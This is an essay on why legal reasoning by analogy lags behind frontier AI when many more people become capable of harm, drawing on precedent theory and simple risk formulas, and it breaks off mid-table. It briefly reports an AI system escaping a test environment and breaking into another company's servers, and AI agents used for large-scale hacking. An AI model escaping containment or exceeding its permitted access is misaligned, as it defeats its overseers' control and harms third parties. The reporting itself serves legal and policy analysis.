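# Why the law lags behind frontier AI: reasoning by analogy when many more people become capable of serious harm

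## The claim that law lags behind frontier AI

Law lag is the delay between a change in what technology allows people to do and a legal rule that fits the change. Critics have complained of it in fields from food safety to genetic testing. The complaint about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is more specific and concerns legal analogy. Courts and regulators usually respond to a new technology by finding an older case or statute about something similar and applying its rule. Many of those rules date from a time when few people could do the harm in question. If general-purpose AI lets many more people do that harm, an old rule may stop working even where the new thing really is similar to the old one.

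Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a hacking campaign from autumn 2026 that illustrates the problem. A Chinese-speaking hacker used instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters to set AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out a long task by itself) on e-commerce sites in four countries. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who watched the agents work, estimated the cost at roughly $5,000, or $50 per break-in. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any.

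Work like this used to need more people. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described an earlier extortion campaign in which one criminal may have hit at least 17 organisations. It wrote that such attacks "would otherwise have required a team of operators" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks*, 2025). The 2026 hacker may well have been skilled, since the short instructions did sketch preferred tactics, so that case is better evidence about the labour an attack needs than about the skill. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a closer example for skill, a novice who breached 14 companies.

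The existing rule for the hacker is clear. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, and sending an AI agent to do it is no defence. It is much less clear which rule applies to the suppliers of the tools. The agents ran on Cairn, a free platform whose author wrote that it "was not designed for hacking attacks", and appear to have used both Anthropic's Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Any of these suppliers might be compared to a shop that sells crowbars, a phone company whose lines criminals use, or an employer whose staff got out of control, and each comparison would lead to a different rule.

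Lawyers are already trying out analogies for AI attacks that no person ordered. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes a software company's lawyer who, with some hesitation, likened the developer to a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked. AI companies have drawn other comparisons in lawsuits over chatbots. According to 정 (2026), in *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*, a Korean account of New York Times reporting, they have argued that a model's output is speech protected by the US Constitution, and have invoked Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what others post. Neither comparison clearly applies when a model logs in to other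 people's servers rather than answering questions. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

The two suppliers in the Cairn case also differ in how much control they keep over their models, which matters for almost every rule one might apply. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic can look for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes the company finding and closing accounts used by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, and politically motivated individuals. DeepSeek has released open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine how it responds), alter them and run them on their own machines, without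 an account that a company could close.

### Two claims in one

The complaint about law and AI bundles together two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim is about method. When judges or officials apply an old rule to a new situation, they also carry over unwritten conditions that the rule's makers could take for granted. If such a condition no longer holds, the rule works badly. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard 2021), a general study of how law responds to technology, gives an example. Under the US Stored Communications Act, the police needed a warrant for an unread email that had been on a server for less than 180 days, but only an administrative subpoena for an older one. That may have made sense while people downloaded their mail and deleted it from the server. Once storage became cheap, people left their mail there, and the 180-day rule let police obtain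 years of private correspondence without a warrant. The unwritten condition here was that storage was expensive, which had nothing to do with how many people were capable of serious harm.

The other claim is that one of these unwritten conditions is a scarcity of capable actors, meaning people, groups, firms or states that could carry out a given harmful act if they chose to. American gun law shows how a rule can depend on the number of capable actors. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires a licence from people who make firearms for sale, but not from those who make them for their own use. Individuals could always build a gun at home, but it took money and expertise, and buying one was easier, so Congress could regulate sales and leave home workshops alone. With a 3D printer and a downloaded file, more people can use the exemption, though its wording is the same. Crootof and Ard see something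 similar in international law, which states wrote largely for themselves and which often presumes the capabilities of a state.

This claim about scarcity could hold even if the claim about method failed, because rule-makers sometimes notice that numbers have changed. In American courts, an injured person once mainly had to prove that the defendant caused the harm. As industrial machinery multiplied injuries in the nineteenth century, the courts began to require proof that the defendant had also failed to take reasonable care. The judges adapted to the rise in injuries, but their change made it harder for injured people to recover damages.

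When more people become capable of harm, existing law can become too harsh for the people it newly reaches, rather than too weak. Congress designed the 1976 copyright regime, including its penalties, for established industries and deliberate large-scale pirates. Home computers then made nearly everyone a potential copier, and a consumer could face damages of up to $150,000, more than the median home costs in many parts of the United States.

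Both claims also leave open whether AI has enlarged the set of people able to cause a particular harm. That is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for breaking into websites than for making a pathogen.

### Three kinds of lag

People who say that the law has fallen behind may mean any of three quite different failures.

There may be no rule that applies. For example, someone who publishes a general platform for AI agents may have no legal duty to consider how strangers will use it. Crootof and Ard call this a gap. Gaps in general don't worry them, because a gap can leave useful room for innovation and seldom shows that earlier lawmakers were careless. Lawmakers didn't need a rule about mass-producing guns at home, for instance, when individuals could not do it.

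A rule may also apply as written and still fail to achieve its purpose. US privacy statutes often name the people they bind, such as librarians who hold a reader's records or financial institutions that hold a customer's. These statutes don't cover companies that gather much the same information from web browsing and phone apps, so people lose their privacy even when everyone the statutes name complies. Such statutes are especially likely to fall short as more actors become capable of the harm they address, because their drafters listed the actors they knew about.

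Finally, a rule may fit the conduct and still fail because officials cannot enforce it against so many people. The hacker in the Cairn case is an example. Fagerland found about two dozen instances of Cairn in criminal use, but only because their operators had inadvertently left them visible on the open web. Nobody knows how many other operators were more careful. A new statute against hacking would not help, because hacking is already illegal. Crootof and Ard treat weak enforcement as one form of a law that covers too little, which is reasonable for their purposes, but it needs its own category here because the remedy is different. A legislature can close a gap in the law by adding a paragraph, but that would not supply investigators or make an anonymous person abroad easier to find.

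### Who can change a rule, and how fast

Whether a lag lasts depends a good deal on where the rule came from.

Common law is the law that judges make by deciding disputes, chiefly in England, the United States and other countries with the English legal tradition. Each decision becomes a precedent, which later courts must or may follow. Common law is in one sense the most adaptable source of law, because judges can extend a precedent to a new technology without anyone's permission. But a court has to wait until somebody sues, it decides only the dispute in front of it, and appeals take years. In 2001 the appeals court in the American antitrust case against Microsoft complained that it was judging conduct six years old, an eternity in the computer industry.

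Within constitutional limits, a legislature can enact any statute, including one that overturns the common law, but it takes up few subjects in any session and may not return to one for decades. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon learned that about half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could do that, and Congress did not act until 1996.

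Legislatures can move faster, and California and New York have already passed statutes on frontier models. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that both statutes cover the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The drafters, too, reasoned by analogy, comparing what a model does to a human crime. At the federal level, senators of both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, but this is still some way from a statute.

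Agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write regulations on subjects over which a legislature has given them power. They have specialists and can revise a technical standard without a legislative vote. In the United States, however, they must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and then defend the result in court, which can take years. An agency also cannot go beyond the powers its statute gives it. In 1990 Congress tied a graduated series of duties to the ozone standard then in force. When the EPA changed the standard in 1997, the duties no longer fit it, and years of litigation followed.

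Lawyers also sort rules by when they apply. Ex ante rules apply before any harm occurs, such as a licence to sell guns or a safety test that a product must pass before release. Ex post rules, such as damages and prison sentences, apply afterwards. Ex post rules deter only people who expect to be caught, so they are more vulnerable than ex ante rules when many anonymous people can cause serious harm. Ex ante rules avoid that weakness only if officials know in advance whom to license or inspect, which is easier with a dozen companies than with everyone who has a laptop.

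### The pacing problem and Jasanoff's objection

The general theory behind complaints of law lag goes back to at least the 1920s, when the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that connected institutions change at different speeds, so the slower ones are always adjusting to the faster. The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave the idea its best-known modern form. ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) quotes his definition of the "pacing problem", in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation", and Marchant (2011) made the case at length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. The argument is that legislators tend to write rules for existing technology as though it would not change, and that the institutions that might revise those rules have been getting slower.

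Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, rejects the idea that law and technology are in a race. In *Making Order*, Jasanoff (2007) treats law lag as a story that lawyers like to tell, partly because judges must present their decisions as following from old rules even when they are doing something new. Her best example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living, genetically engineered bacterium. Chief Justice Burger wrote that courts could no more stop scientists from probing the unknown than King Canute could command the tides. Yet the decision was highly inventive, because it recognised a new kind of property and so opened the way to investment and research that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. In a later California case, judges held that patients have no property rights in cells that doctors remove from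 them, which settled who would profit from the discoveries. Jasanoff calls this process co-production, meaning that law and technology shape each other rather than one simply coming first.

Crootof and Ard agree with her about the slogan. They consider lags the exception because most existing law applies to most new technology most of the time. They point out that the inventor of a wholly new device can still be taken to court for hitting someone with it.

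This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the law must always trail behind. It weakens the two claims above much less, because they concern whether a rule fits, not how fast anyone wrote it. A rule that works only while few people can do a certain harm will stop working when many can, whether or not earlier legal decisions helped to bring that about. Crootof and Ard's own examples, home-made guns and international law that applies only to states, fit this pattern. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who wants new AI law confined to genuinely new capabilities, makes the same point about biological weapons in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He argues that officials can more or less monitor what states acquire but cannot watch everyone.

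Jasanoff's objection does mean that lawmakers cannot excuse the lag as inevitable. Leaving developers free to publish model weights is a legal choice, and it affects how many people become capable of serious harm. Even critics of the pacing problem accept that the timing of such choices matters. Crootof and Ard cite the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and that by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is often too embedded to control. With an open-weight model, much of that control is lost on the day of release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies and later rules can govern only what people do with them.

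## How legal reasoning by analogy works and what it leaves out

A lawyer who reasons by analogy finds an earlier case that resembles the new one, states the rule behind the earlier decision, works out which similarities and differences matter to that rule, and then applies it or declines to. Edward Levi, a legal scholar and later US Attorney General, gave the classic account in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). His main point was that judges restate the rule whenever they compare a new case with the old ones, so "the rules change as the rules are applied".

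The rule set by a precedent is hard to state because the facts of the case can be described more or less generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* discusses a case in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The product could be described as a beverage, an article for human use, or a thing that could injure someone if its maker was careless. The more general the description, the more later cases the decision governs, and judges seldom settle on one wording. Which similarities matter also depends on the dispute, so a knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons but like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery.

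The weight of the earlier decision depends on whether its ruling covers the new case. If it does, a lower court must either follow the precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. If the new case only resembles the earlier one, the judge weighs the analogy along with other considerations and may reject it. The lawyer who compared an AI developer to the owner of an escaped tiger was making this second kind of argument, because the rulings on tigers don't cover software.

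### From a jar of poison to a Buick

Levi's best-known example is a line of cases about who may sue the maker of a dangerous thing. In 1842 an English court held that a coach driver could not sue the man who had supplied an unsound coach, because the supplier's contract was with the Postmaster General, not with the driver. American courts adopted the same rule.

Ten years later, in *Thomas v. Winchester*, New York's highest court heard a case that the rule handled badly. A doctor had prescribed extract of dandelion for Mary Ann Thomas, and her husband bought a jar from a druggist. The decision, which CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law* reprints, describes dandelion as "a simple and harmless medicine". The jar held belladonna, a deadly poison, which Winchester's business had mislabelled. Thomas had never dealt with Winchester, but the court let her recover damages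 from him because mislabelled poison puts lives in imminent danger.

For the next six decades, New York judges had to decide whether each new object was more like the poison or more like the coach. They put a flywheel (1870) and a steam boiler (1873) with the coach, so the makers owed nothing to strangers. They put a painter's scaffold (1882) and a restaurant's coffee urn (1909) with the poison. By then it was hard to explain why an urn was dangerous in itself and a boiler was not.

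*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) ended the sorting. A wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's car collapsed, throwing him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care if carelessness would make its product a danger to life and limb and it knows that people other than the first buyer will use the product without testing it again. Cardozo presented this as an application of *Thomas*, but in effect it made the exception for poison the general rule.

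That took 64 years, and other courts took longer. Massachusetts did not accept the new rule until 1946. Even in New York, mid-level appeal courts hindered the rule about as often as they helped it, according to *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026).

Part of the delay may have come from judges comparing the products themselves, such as an urn with a boiler. This did not reveal the bigger change over those decades, which was in how people got their goods. Factories increasingly sold through dealers to strangers, so an injured person was less likely to have a contract with the maker. Cardozo recognized this change when he remarked that precedents from the age of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel. Judges can therefore adapt an old rule to a mass market without help from a legislature, but it took them two generations to do so.

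### Whether analogy is a distinct kind of reasoning

Legal theorists disagree about whether legal reasoning by analogy is a special form of reasoning or a loose version of a more familiar kind.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, defended reasoning by analogy in a 1993 article. He argued that it makes sense to start from cases because people are often surer of their judgement about a concrete case than of any theory that would explain it. In a later article that Crootof and Ard cite, he added that a legal system has to let people agree on particular outcomes even when they disagree about first principles. For example, two judges may both think that a coffee urn is like a scaffold but disagree about what negligence law is for.

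Scott Brewer gave a stricter account of analogy in 1996. On this account, a lawyer looks at some decided cases and guesses a rule that would explain them. The lawyer then tests the guess by asking whether there are good reasons for such a rule and whether it gives acceptable results in other cases, and revises it if necessary. After this testing, the lawyer applies the rule to the new case by ordinary deduction.

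Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin deny that analogy is a distinct form of legal reasoning. Any two situations are alike in countless ways and unlike in countless others, so similarity alone cannot determine how a judge should decide. The judge is either deducing a result from a rule or working out what would be best, as anyone might, without really relying on the earlier case. Alexander also objects to the principles that lawyers extract from past decisions. Some of those decisions were mistaken, so a principle that fits them will be partly mistaken too, and it is unclear why a judge should use it instead of the correct one. A common reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an imperfect principle can still carry some weight within a legal system if it explains the existing cases and comes close to the correct principle.

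Lloyd Weinreb's *Legal Reason* (2005) defends analogy more boldly, as a valid form of reasoning that everyone uses in daily life. Weinreb counts Levi and Sunstein among those who think it logically flawed, so even analogy's defenders disagree about whether it is logically sound.

Even someone who rejects Alexander and Sherwin's conclusion can use their argument that a resemblance is no reason to extend a rule until somebody explains why it matters to the rule. Brewer's account requires that explanation at the testing stage. Sunstein's makes it optional, which is an advantage when judges disagree about fundamentals. But judges who never had to settle why an old rule worked may not notice when circumstances change and it stops working.

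### Precedents as sets of factors

Researchers in AI and law have tried to model precisely how precedents constrain later decisions. Their models help show where legal reasoning can overlook a change in how many people are capable of serious harm. In 1987 Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about American trade-secret disputes by comparing them with 30 stored cases. It cited a case for one side, responded for the other side by distinguishing that case or citing another, and then rebutted the response.

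A later program, CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases, described each case as a list of factors, which are types of fact that favour one side. In a trade-secret case, for instance, the plaintiff's having taken security measures is a factor that favours the plaintiff. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) sets out how an opponent distinguishes a precedent in this scheme. If the plaintiff cites a case that an earlier plaintiff won, the defendant can point to a factor that helped the earlier plaintiff but is missing now, or one that helps the defendant now but was missing then.

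The philosopher John Horty developed this idea into a theory of when a precedent binds. In the simpler of his two best-known models, as described in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a court must decide a new case the same way as an earlier one if all the differences between them make the new case at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, meaning "with all the more reason".

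Suppose that the defendant won the earlier case. Let D₁ be the set of factors that favoured the defendant and P₁ the set that favoured the plaintiff, and let D₂ and P₂ be the corresponding sets in the new case. The precedent binds the later court if

D₁ ⊆ D₂ and P₂ ⊆ P₁.

The defendant still has every point in its favor that it had before, and the plaintiff has gained none. If a court finds for the plaintiff anyway, the precedents become inconsistent, and a third dispute may arise in which one precedent requires the plaintiff to win and another requires the defendant to win.

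Horty's other model also includes the earlier court's reason for its decision. If the court found for the defendant because of a single factor, then in this model that factor outweighs all the plaintiff's factors together. A later defendant who has that factor must win against the same opposing factors, even without the first defendant's other factors. Precedents therefore bind more cases, but the model still depends entirely on the factors that somebody wrote down.

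### The same factors and a thousand times as many people

Suppose a company sells a program that finds weaknesses in computer networks. A stranger uses it to break into a warehouse firm's computers, and the firm sues the company and loses. Many years later, another firm brings the same claim against the supplier of a newer program that does more of the work by itself.

| | Earlier case | Later case |
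|---|---|---|
| Factors for the victim | Supplier knew that some people misuse such programs; supplier did not screen customers | The same |
| Factors for the supplier | Program has lawful uses; supplier warned against misuse; a stranger chose to commit the crime | The same |
| People able to break in with the program (not recorded as a factor) | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Result | Supplier wins | Supplier must win |

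Under either of Horty's models, the precedent binds the later court because the two cases have identical factors. Yet screening customers may be worth its cost only in the later case. Suppose that each year one capable person in a thousand uses the program for a break-in, that each break-in costs the victim $50,000, and that screening would cost the supplier $1 million a year and stop half the break-ins. In the earlier case there are two break-ins a year, so screening would prevent one and save $50,000, a twentieth of its cost. In the later case there are 2,000 break-ins a year, so screening would prevent 1,000 and save $50 million, 50 times its cost.

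This holds even if the newly capable people are less ill-intentioned than the original 2,000. With two million capable people, screening pays for itself if more than one in 50,000 of them commits a break-in. Screening might cost more or work less well with a larger group, and a court would have to look into that, but the earlier decision gives it no reason to do so.

Lawyers find factors largely by asking why one case came out differently from another, which made it easy to overlook the number of people who could misuse the program. That number did not vary among cases heard in the same year, so it could not explain why their outcomes differed. It changed only over many years, and by then lawyers were reading opinions that did not mention it. A trial also concentrates on a few people. The warehouse firm has to show what the supplier and one intruder did, while the other people capable of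 misusing the program are not parties and most have done nothing wrong.

Even if a court had recorded "few people can do this" as a factor for the supplier, that would have solved only part of the problem. If that factor is missing from the later case, the supplier's factors in the precedent (D₁) are no longer a subset of its factors in the later case (D₂), and the later court is free to depart from the precedent. But *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* explains that in the CATO scheme, losing a factor weakens one party's case without usually counting in the opponent's favor, so the victim still needs a separate factor.

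A court could treat wide capability as a factor for the victim. P₂ would then contain a factor that P₁ lacked, so the precedent would no longer bind, and the court could decide either way. If it found for the victim, its decision would constrain later courts. Ordinary legal practice doesn't forbid this, and even a lower court may distinguish a decision that it has no power to overrule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a court may not distinguish a precedent on a ground that was already present in the earlier case, because that would imply that the earlier court got it wrong. But the earlier case did not involve two million capable people.

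A yes-or-no factor is a crude way to record a number. HYPO used what Ashley called dimensions, along which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side. For example, the more disclosures the plaintiff had made of the supposed secret, the weaker the plaintiff's claim. So trade-secret lawyers already have a way to reason about how far knowledge has spread. If the number of people capable of a harmful act were a similar dimension, then, all else equal, the old decision would settle disputes in which 2,000 people or fewer could do the act, and a new decision for the victim would settle those in which two million or more could. Disputes between those numbers would stay open until someone sued. The parties would also have to prove the number, probably through expert witnesses who disagree.

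### Which features of a technology count

Crootof and Ard's account of analogy can include this sort of factor. They tell lawyers to look for a technology's legally salient characteristics, meaning the features that matter to the particular legal question. A car's four wheels may matter when deciding whether a statute about wagon axles covers cars, but not when the statute sets speed limits. Drawing on the legal scholar Jack Balkin, they list features that might be salient: the technology's design, the activities it makes possible, the power relations it affects and "what actors are empowered". They add that lawyers should re-examine an analogy as time passes and the technology changes.

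There is a strong argument that reasoning by analogy can cope with a larger set of capable actors. If a rule works only because few people can do a certain harm, then the number of people who can do it is relevant to the analogy, and a lawyer who ignores it has used the method badly. *MacPherson* shows that judges can respond to a change in how a whole market works. Some scholars think that judges regularly make a comparable correction in the American law of police searches when a new technology gives either the police or criminals an advantage. They call this equilibrium adjustment.

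What survives this reply is a more modest complaint about how often judges will manage it, and how soon. A party has to raise the point and prove it, and the judge has to believe that the rule's purpose depends on it. Crootof and Ard admit that the last of these is partly subjective. In 1916, the year of *MacPherson*, a federal judge in Montana had to decide whether a statute that let officials seize wagons carrying liquor into prohibited areas also covered a car. If the statute's purpose was to stop the liquor, it could have. The judge read it as covering wagons only. (For crimes the law often forbids extension by analogy altogether, so there the number of capable actors may not help a prosecutor even if everyone agrees that it matters.)

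Judges who agree on the facts can still choose different comparisons. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Aereo infringed copyright by renting tiny antennas to subscribers, who used them to record broadcast television and send it to their own devices. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a digital video recorder, which earlier courts had allowed. The majority emphasised that Aereo was profiting from other people's programmes, compared it to a cable company, and ruled against it. The dissenting judges compared it to a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card, which would make the patrons mainly responsible for the copying.

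These comparisons also direct attention to different numbers of people. Comparing the service to a home antenna makes people think of a single viewer recording a single programme, and that viewer does the same thing whether the service has ten subscribers or a million. Comparing it to a cable company makes them think of the whole business and its audience. The choice of analogy can therefore determine, without any argument about scale, whether people consider it at all.

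A lawyer who asks which of two analogies fits better has already assumed that one of the existing regimes applies, while one who asks whether any analogy fits leans toward calling for new law. The best analogy can also depend on the legal question, as it does for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Crootof and Ard think that ordinary weapons are a workable comparison for rules about how armies may use them. For the question of who is responsible when one malfunctions, the closest matches are child soldiers and animals used in combat, because they too can act independently and are not deterred by the threat of punishment. But international criminal law holds neither children nor animals individually liable, so this comparison only reveals a gap in the law.

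### Dangerous and entrenched analogies

Some analogies do serious damage. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, so a submarine could not sink an enemy merchant ship without first getting its passengers and crew to safety. But a small submarine has no room for extra passengers and cannot safely escort a captured ship into port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War.

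Crootof and Ard give another example that bears directly on people becoming capable of serious harm. Some AI researchers have argued for open publication by analogy with software security, where announcing a flaw lets the vendor fix it. The analogy leaves out how much easier it is to fix software than whatever a new AI capability might exploit. If an AI system makes persuasive fraud easier to commit, no vendor can release an update that makes people harder to deceive. Publication gives attackers and defenders the same information, so it helps on balance only if defenders can make better use of it.

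A bad analogy can also last, which Crootof and Ard call analogical entrenchment. The submarine treaties still bind the states that signed them, so those states have to find strained legal justifications for what their navies do. An awkward rule may last because people value stability or because the technology develops to suit it. Companies can remotely switch off the internet-connected household devices they sell, for example, and a court might compare such a company to a repossession agent, a public utility or a landlord. Each comparison gives the company different duties, and once a court chooses one, companies will design their products and contracts around it.

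The timing of an analogy matters when the number of people capable of serious harm is growing, because rulings become entrenched. A court may compare a developer to an ordinary toolmaker while only experts can do harm with its product, and be right at the time. Developers then build their businesses on that ruling. Once many more people can do the harm, a court that wants to distinguish the ruling has to upset arrangements that people made in good faith.

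### Four comparisons for AI

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 things people have compared AI to, from a "stochastic parrot" to the new electricity, and the policy concerns each comparison highlights. Such language seems to have a limited effect on the general public. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" were more inclined to favour law-and-order policies than people who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of both groups supported those policies. A comparison can matter more in court, where it may determine which body of law applies.

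If a model is treated as a **tool**, it raises questions of engineering and reliability, and the law mainly holds the user responsible. The seller of a hammer is not usually liable for an assault committed with it. If the model is treated as a **product**, it falls under safety regulation and the liability for defects that grew out of *MacPherson*. Maas warns that product-safety law may be a poor model for AI governance because it does not cover risks that arise during development, or damage to fundamental rights that is hard to describe as harm to a consumer. A model that competently does what a criminal asks is also not obviously defective.

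The catalogue has no separate entry for a **speaker**, but Maas discusses the American version of that comparison. If a chatbot is like a search engine, its developer may get some of the protection that Section 230 gives online platforms. That protection does not apply if the developer is responsible for creating the content, in which case the developer may be liable for what the chatbot writes. In 2014 a federal court in New York stretched older speech precedents about newspapers to cover a search engine's results, and critics objected that newspapers and search engines play different roles in society.

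If a model is an **agent**, the natural comparison is with an employee, whose employer is generally liable for wrongs committed in the course of the job. Maas's concerns under this heading include incomplete instructions and harm caused by agents interacting with one another. A court can use more than one comparison for the same machine. Crootof and Ard suggest that a self-driving truck might count as a vehicle when a court applies speed limits, and as a servant when it decides whether the owner must pay for an accident.

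The legal effect of a thousandfold rise in the number of people who can do harm would depend on which of these comparisons a court used. Under the tool comparison, each wrongdoer is responsible for their own act, so the rise only means that the police have more people to find. Under the employee comparison, each person answers for their own agent, which largely leaves out the company that supplied agents to everyone. Under the speaker comparison, the rise may even count in the developer's favour, because free-speech law generally treats a wider audience for information as a good thing. Only the product comparison clearly lets courts take the rise into account, in jurisdictions where they judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits.

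A few of the other analogies in Maas do emphasize the number of actors capable of serious harm. Comparing AI to a weapon raises questions of proliferation and traceability, and comparing it to a hacker's tool raises the possibility of larger attacks. But the weapon analogy also brings in weapons law, including licences and export controls, even though most people use general-purpose models for ordinary tasks such as writing emails or code.

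## How AI enlarges the set of capable actors

The jump from 2,000 people to two million in the screening example was hypothetical, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any harmful act. Suppose that N actors are capable of the act and that each has a chance p of attempting it in a given year. Each actor then has a chance 1 − p of leaving it alone. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody attempts it is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one attempt is

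1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| Capable actors (N) | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Expected attempts per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

If each capable actor has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the average wait for an attempt is about 100,000 years with ten actors and one year with a million, even if no individual becomes more malicious. The legal scholars Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum describe this effect as mass empowerment. The number of attempts is usually the more useful figure for fraud or burglary, but the chance of at least one attempt matters more for an engineered pandemic, because a single attempt may be too many.

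Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation can survive once some of its members are able to destroy it. Sotos calls the number of such actors E and the yearly chance that each one acts P. The chance that the civilisation lasts y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey). Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which for small P is roughly

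0.7 / (E × P) years.

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Nuclear weapon designs are fairly well known, but an actor counts only if it could also obtain and deliver enough weapons. For civilization to have a median survival of 1,000 years with two such actors, each can have at most a 0.035% chance per year of destroying it. With 10,000 actors, the limit falls to about one in 14 million. Sotos thinks biotechnology could push E that high, because pathogens spread by themselves and nobody will want to give up techniques that also cure diseases.

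To estimate how many people might come within reach of such a capability, Sotos counted people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The count came to more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Sotos grants that far fewer people engineer organisms. Making and releasing a weapon also requires much more than writing a paper on a genetic technique, so these figures are at most a guess at how many people could become capable if some new method made the remaining steps easy. Sotos's conclusion that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries depends as much on P as on the number of capable people, and nobody has measured P.

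### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but real attackers respond to the same wars, grievances and online forums. Suppose nobody wants to attack in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth year everyone's p is one in 100,000. A million capable actors still make one attempt a year on average, but about ten attempts now fall in the same year, and the chance of at least one in a randomly chosen year drops from 63% to about 10%. Hospitals and police may find ten attacks in one year harder to cope with than one a year for ten years.

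Actors also differ in how likely they are to attack. As long as every actor's p is small, this hardly changes the result, which depends on the sum of the individual chances. But as Sotos points out, if a single capable actor is certain to act, the others no longer matter. A spread of values around an average P makes survival less likely when it comes from differences between actors. Sotos claims that it always does, but this is wrong for uncertainty about a rate that all actors share, as the example of one bad year in ten shows.

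People who become capable through AI may differ from today's experts in how likely they are to attack. Someone who spends ten years becoming a virologist has teachers, employers and colleagues who might notice an interest in killing people. Someone who became capable in a month with the help of an AI model might have no such colleagues, and might have set out to learn in order to attack. But most people who use a powerful model never think of attacking anybody. Multiplying the rate of attacks among today's experts by the new number of capable people could therefore give an answer that is far too low or far too high.

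The historical record does little to settle how many attacks would follow if more people became capable of them. Suppose nobody has attempted a certain kind of attack in 50 years. At the 95% confidence level, that is compatible with any rate up to about 0.06 attempts a year. If 100,000 people were capable all along, each one's chance of attempting it in a given year is at most about one in 1.7 million, and a million capable people would make fewer than one attempt a year. If only 100 people were capable, that chance could be as high as one in 1,700, and a million capable people could make 600 attempts a year. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, leans towards the second possibility for bioterrorism. It argues that attacks have been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people would be motivated if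 the means were widely available. That may be right, but the rarity of past attacks is not evidence for it, because a lack of motive would have produced the same record.

Finally, the formula gives the chance of at least one attempt. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − ps)^N. With a million actors, p at one in a million and s at one in a thousand, the chance of a success is 0.1% a year, compared with 63% for an attempt. Sotos's model omits s because it assumes the weapon always works.

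### Chains of steps

An attacker usually has to complete several steps in a row. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack this way to find out whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones are the greater danger. In their model, power is very unequal, and an actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. They found that if an attack did occur, the attacker would probably be a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely attackers. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one largely determines who succeeds.

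A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are ten strong actors, each with a 90% chance of passing any step, and 100,000 weak ones, each with a 10% chance. If all of them tried, the expected number of successes would be:

| | Strong actors | Weak actors |
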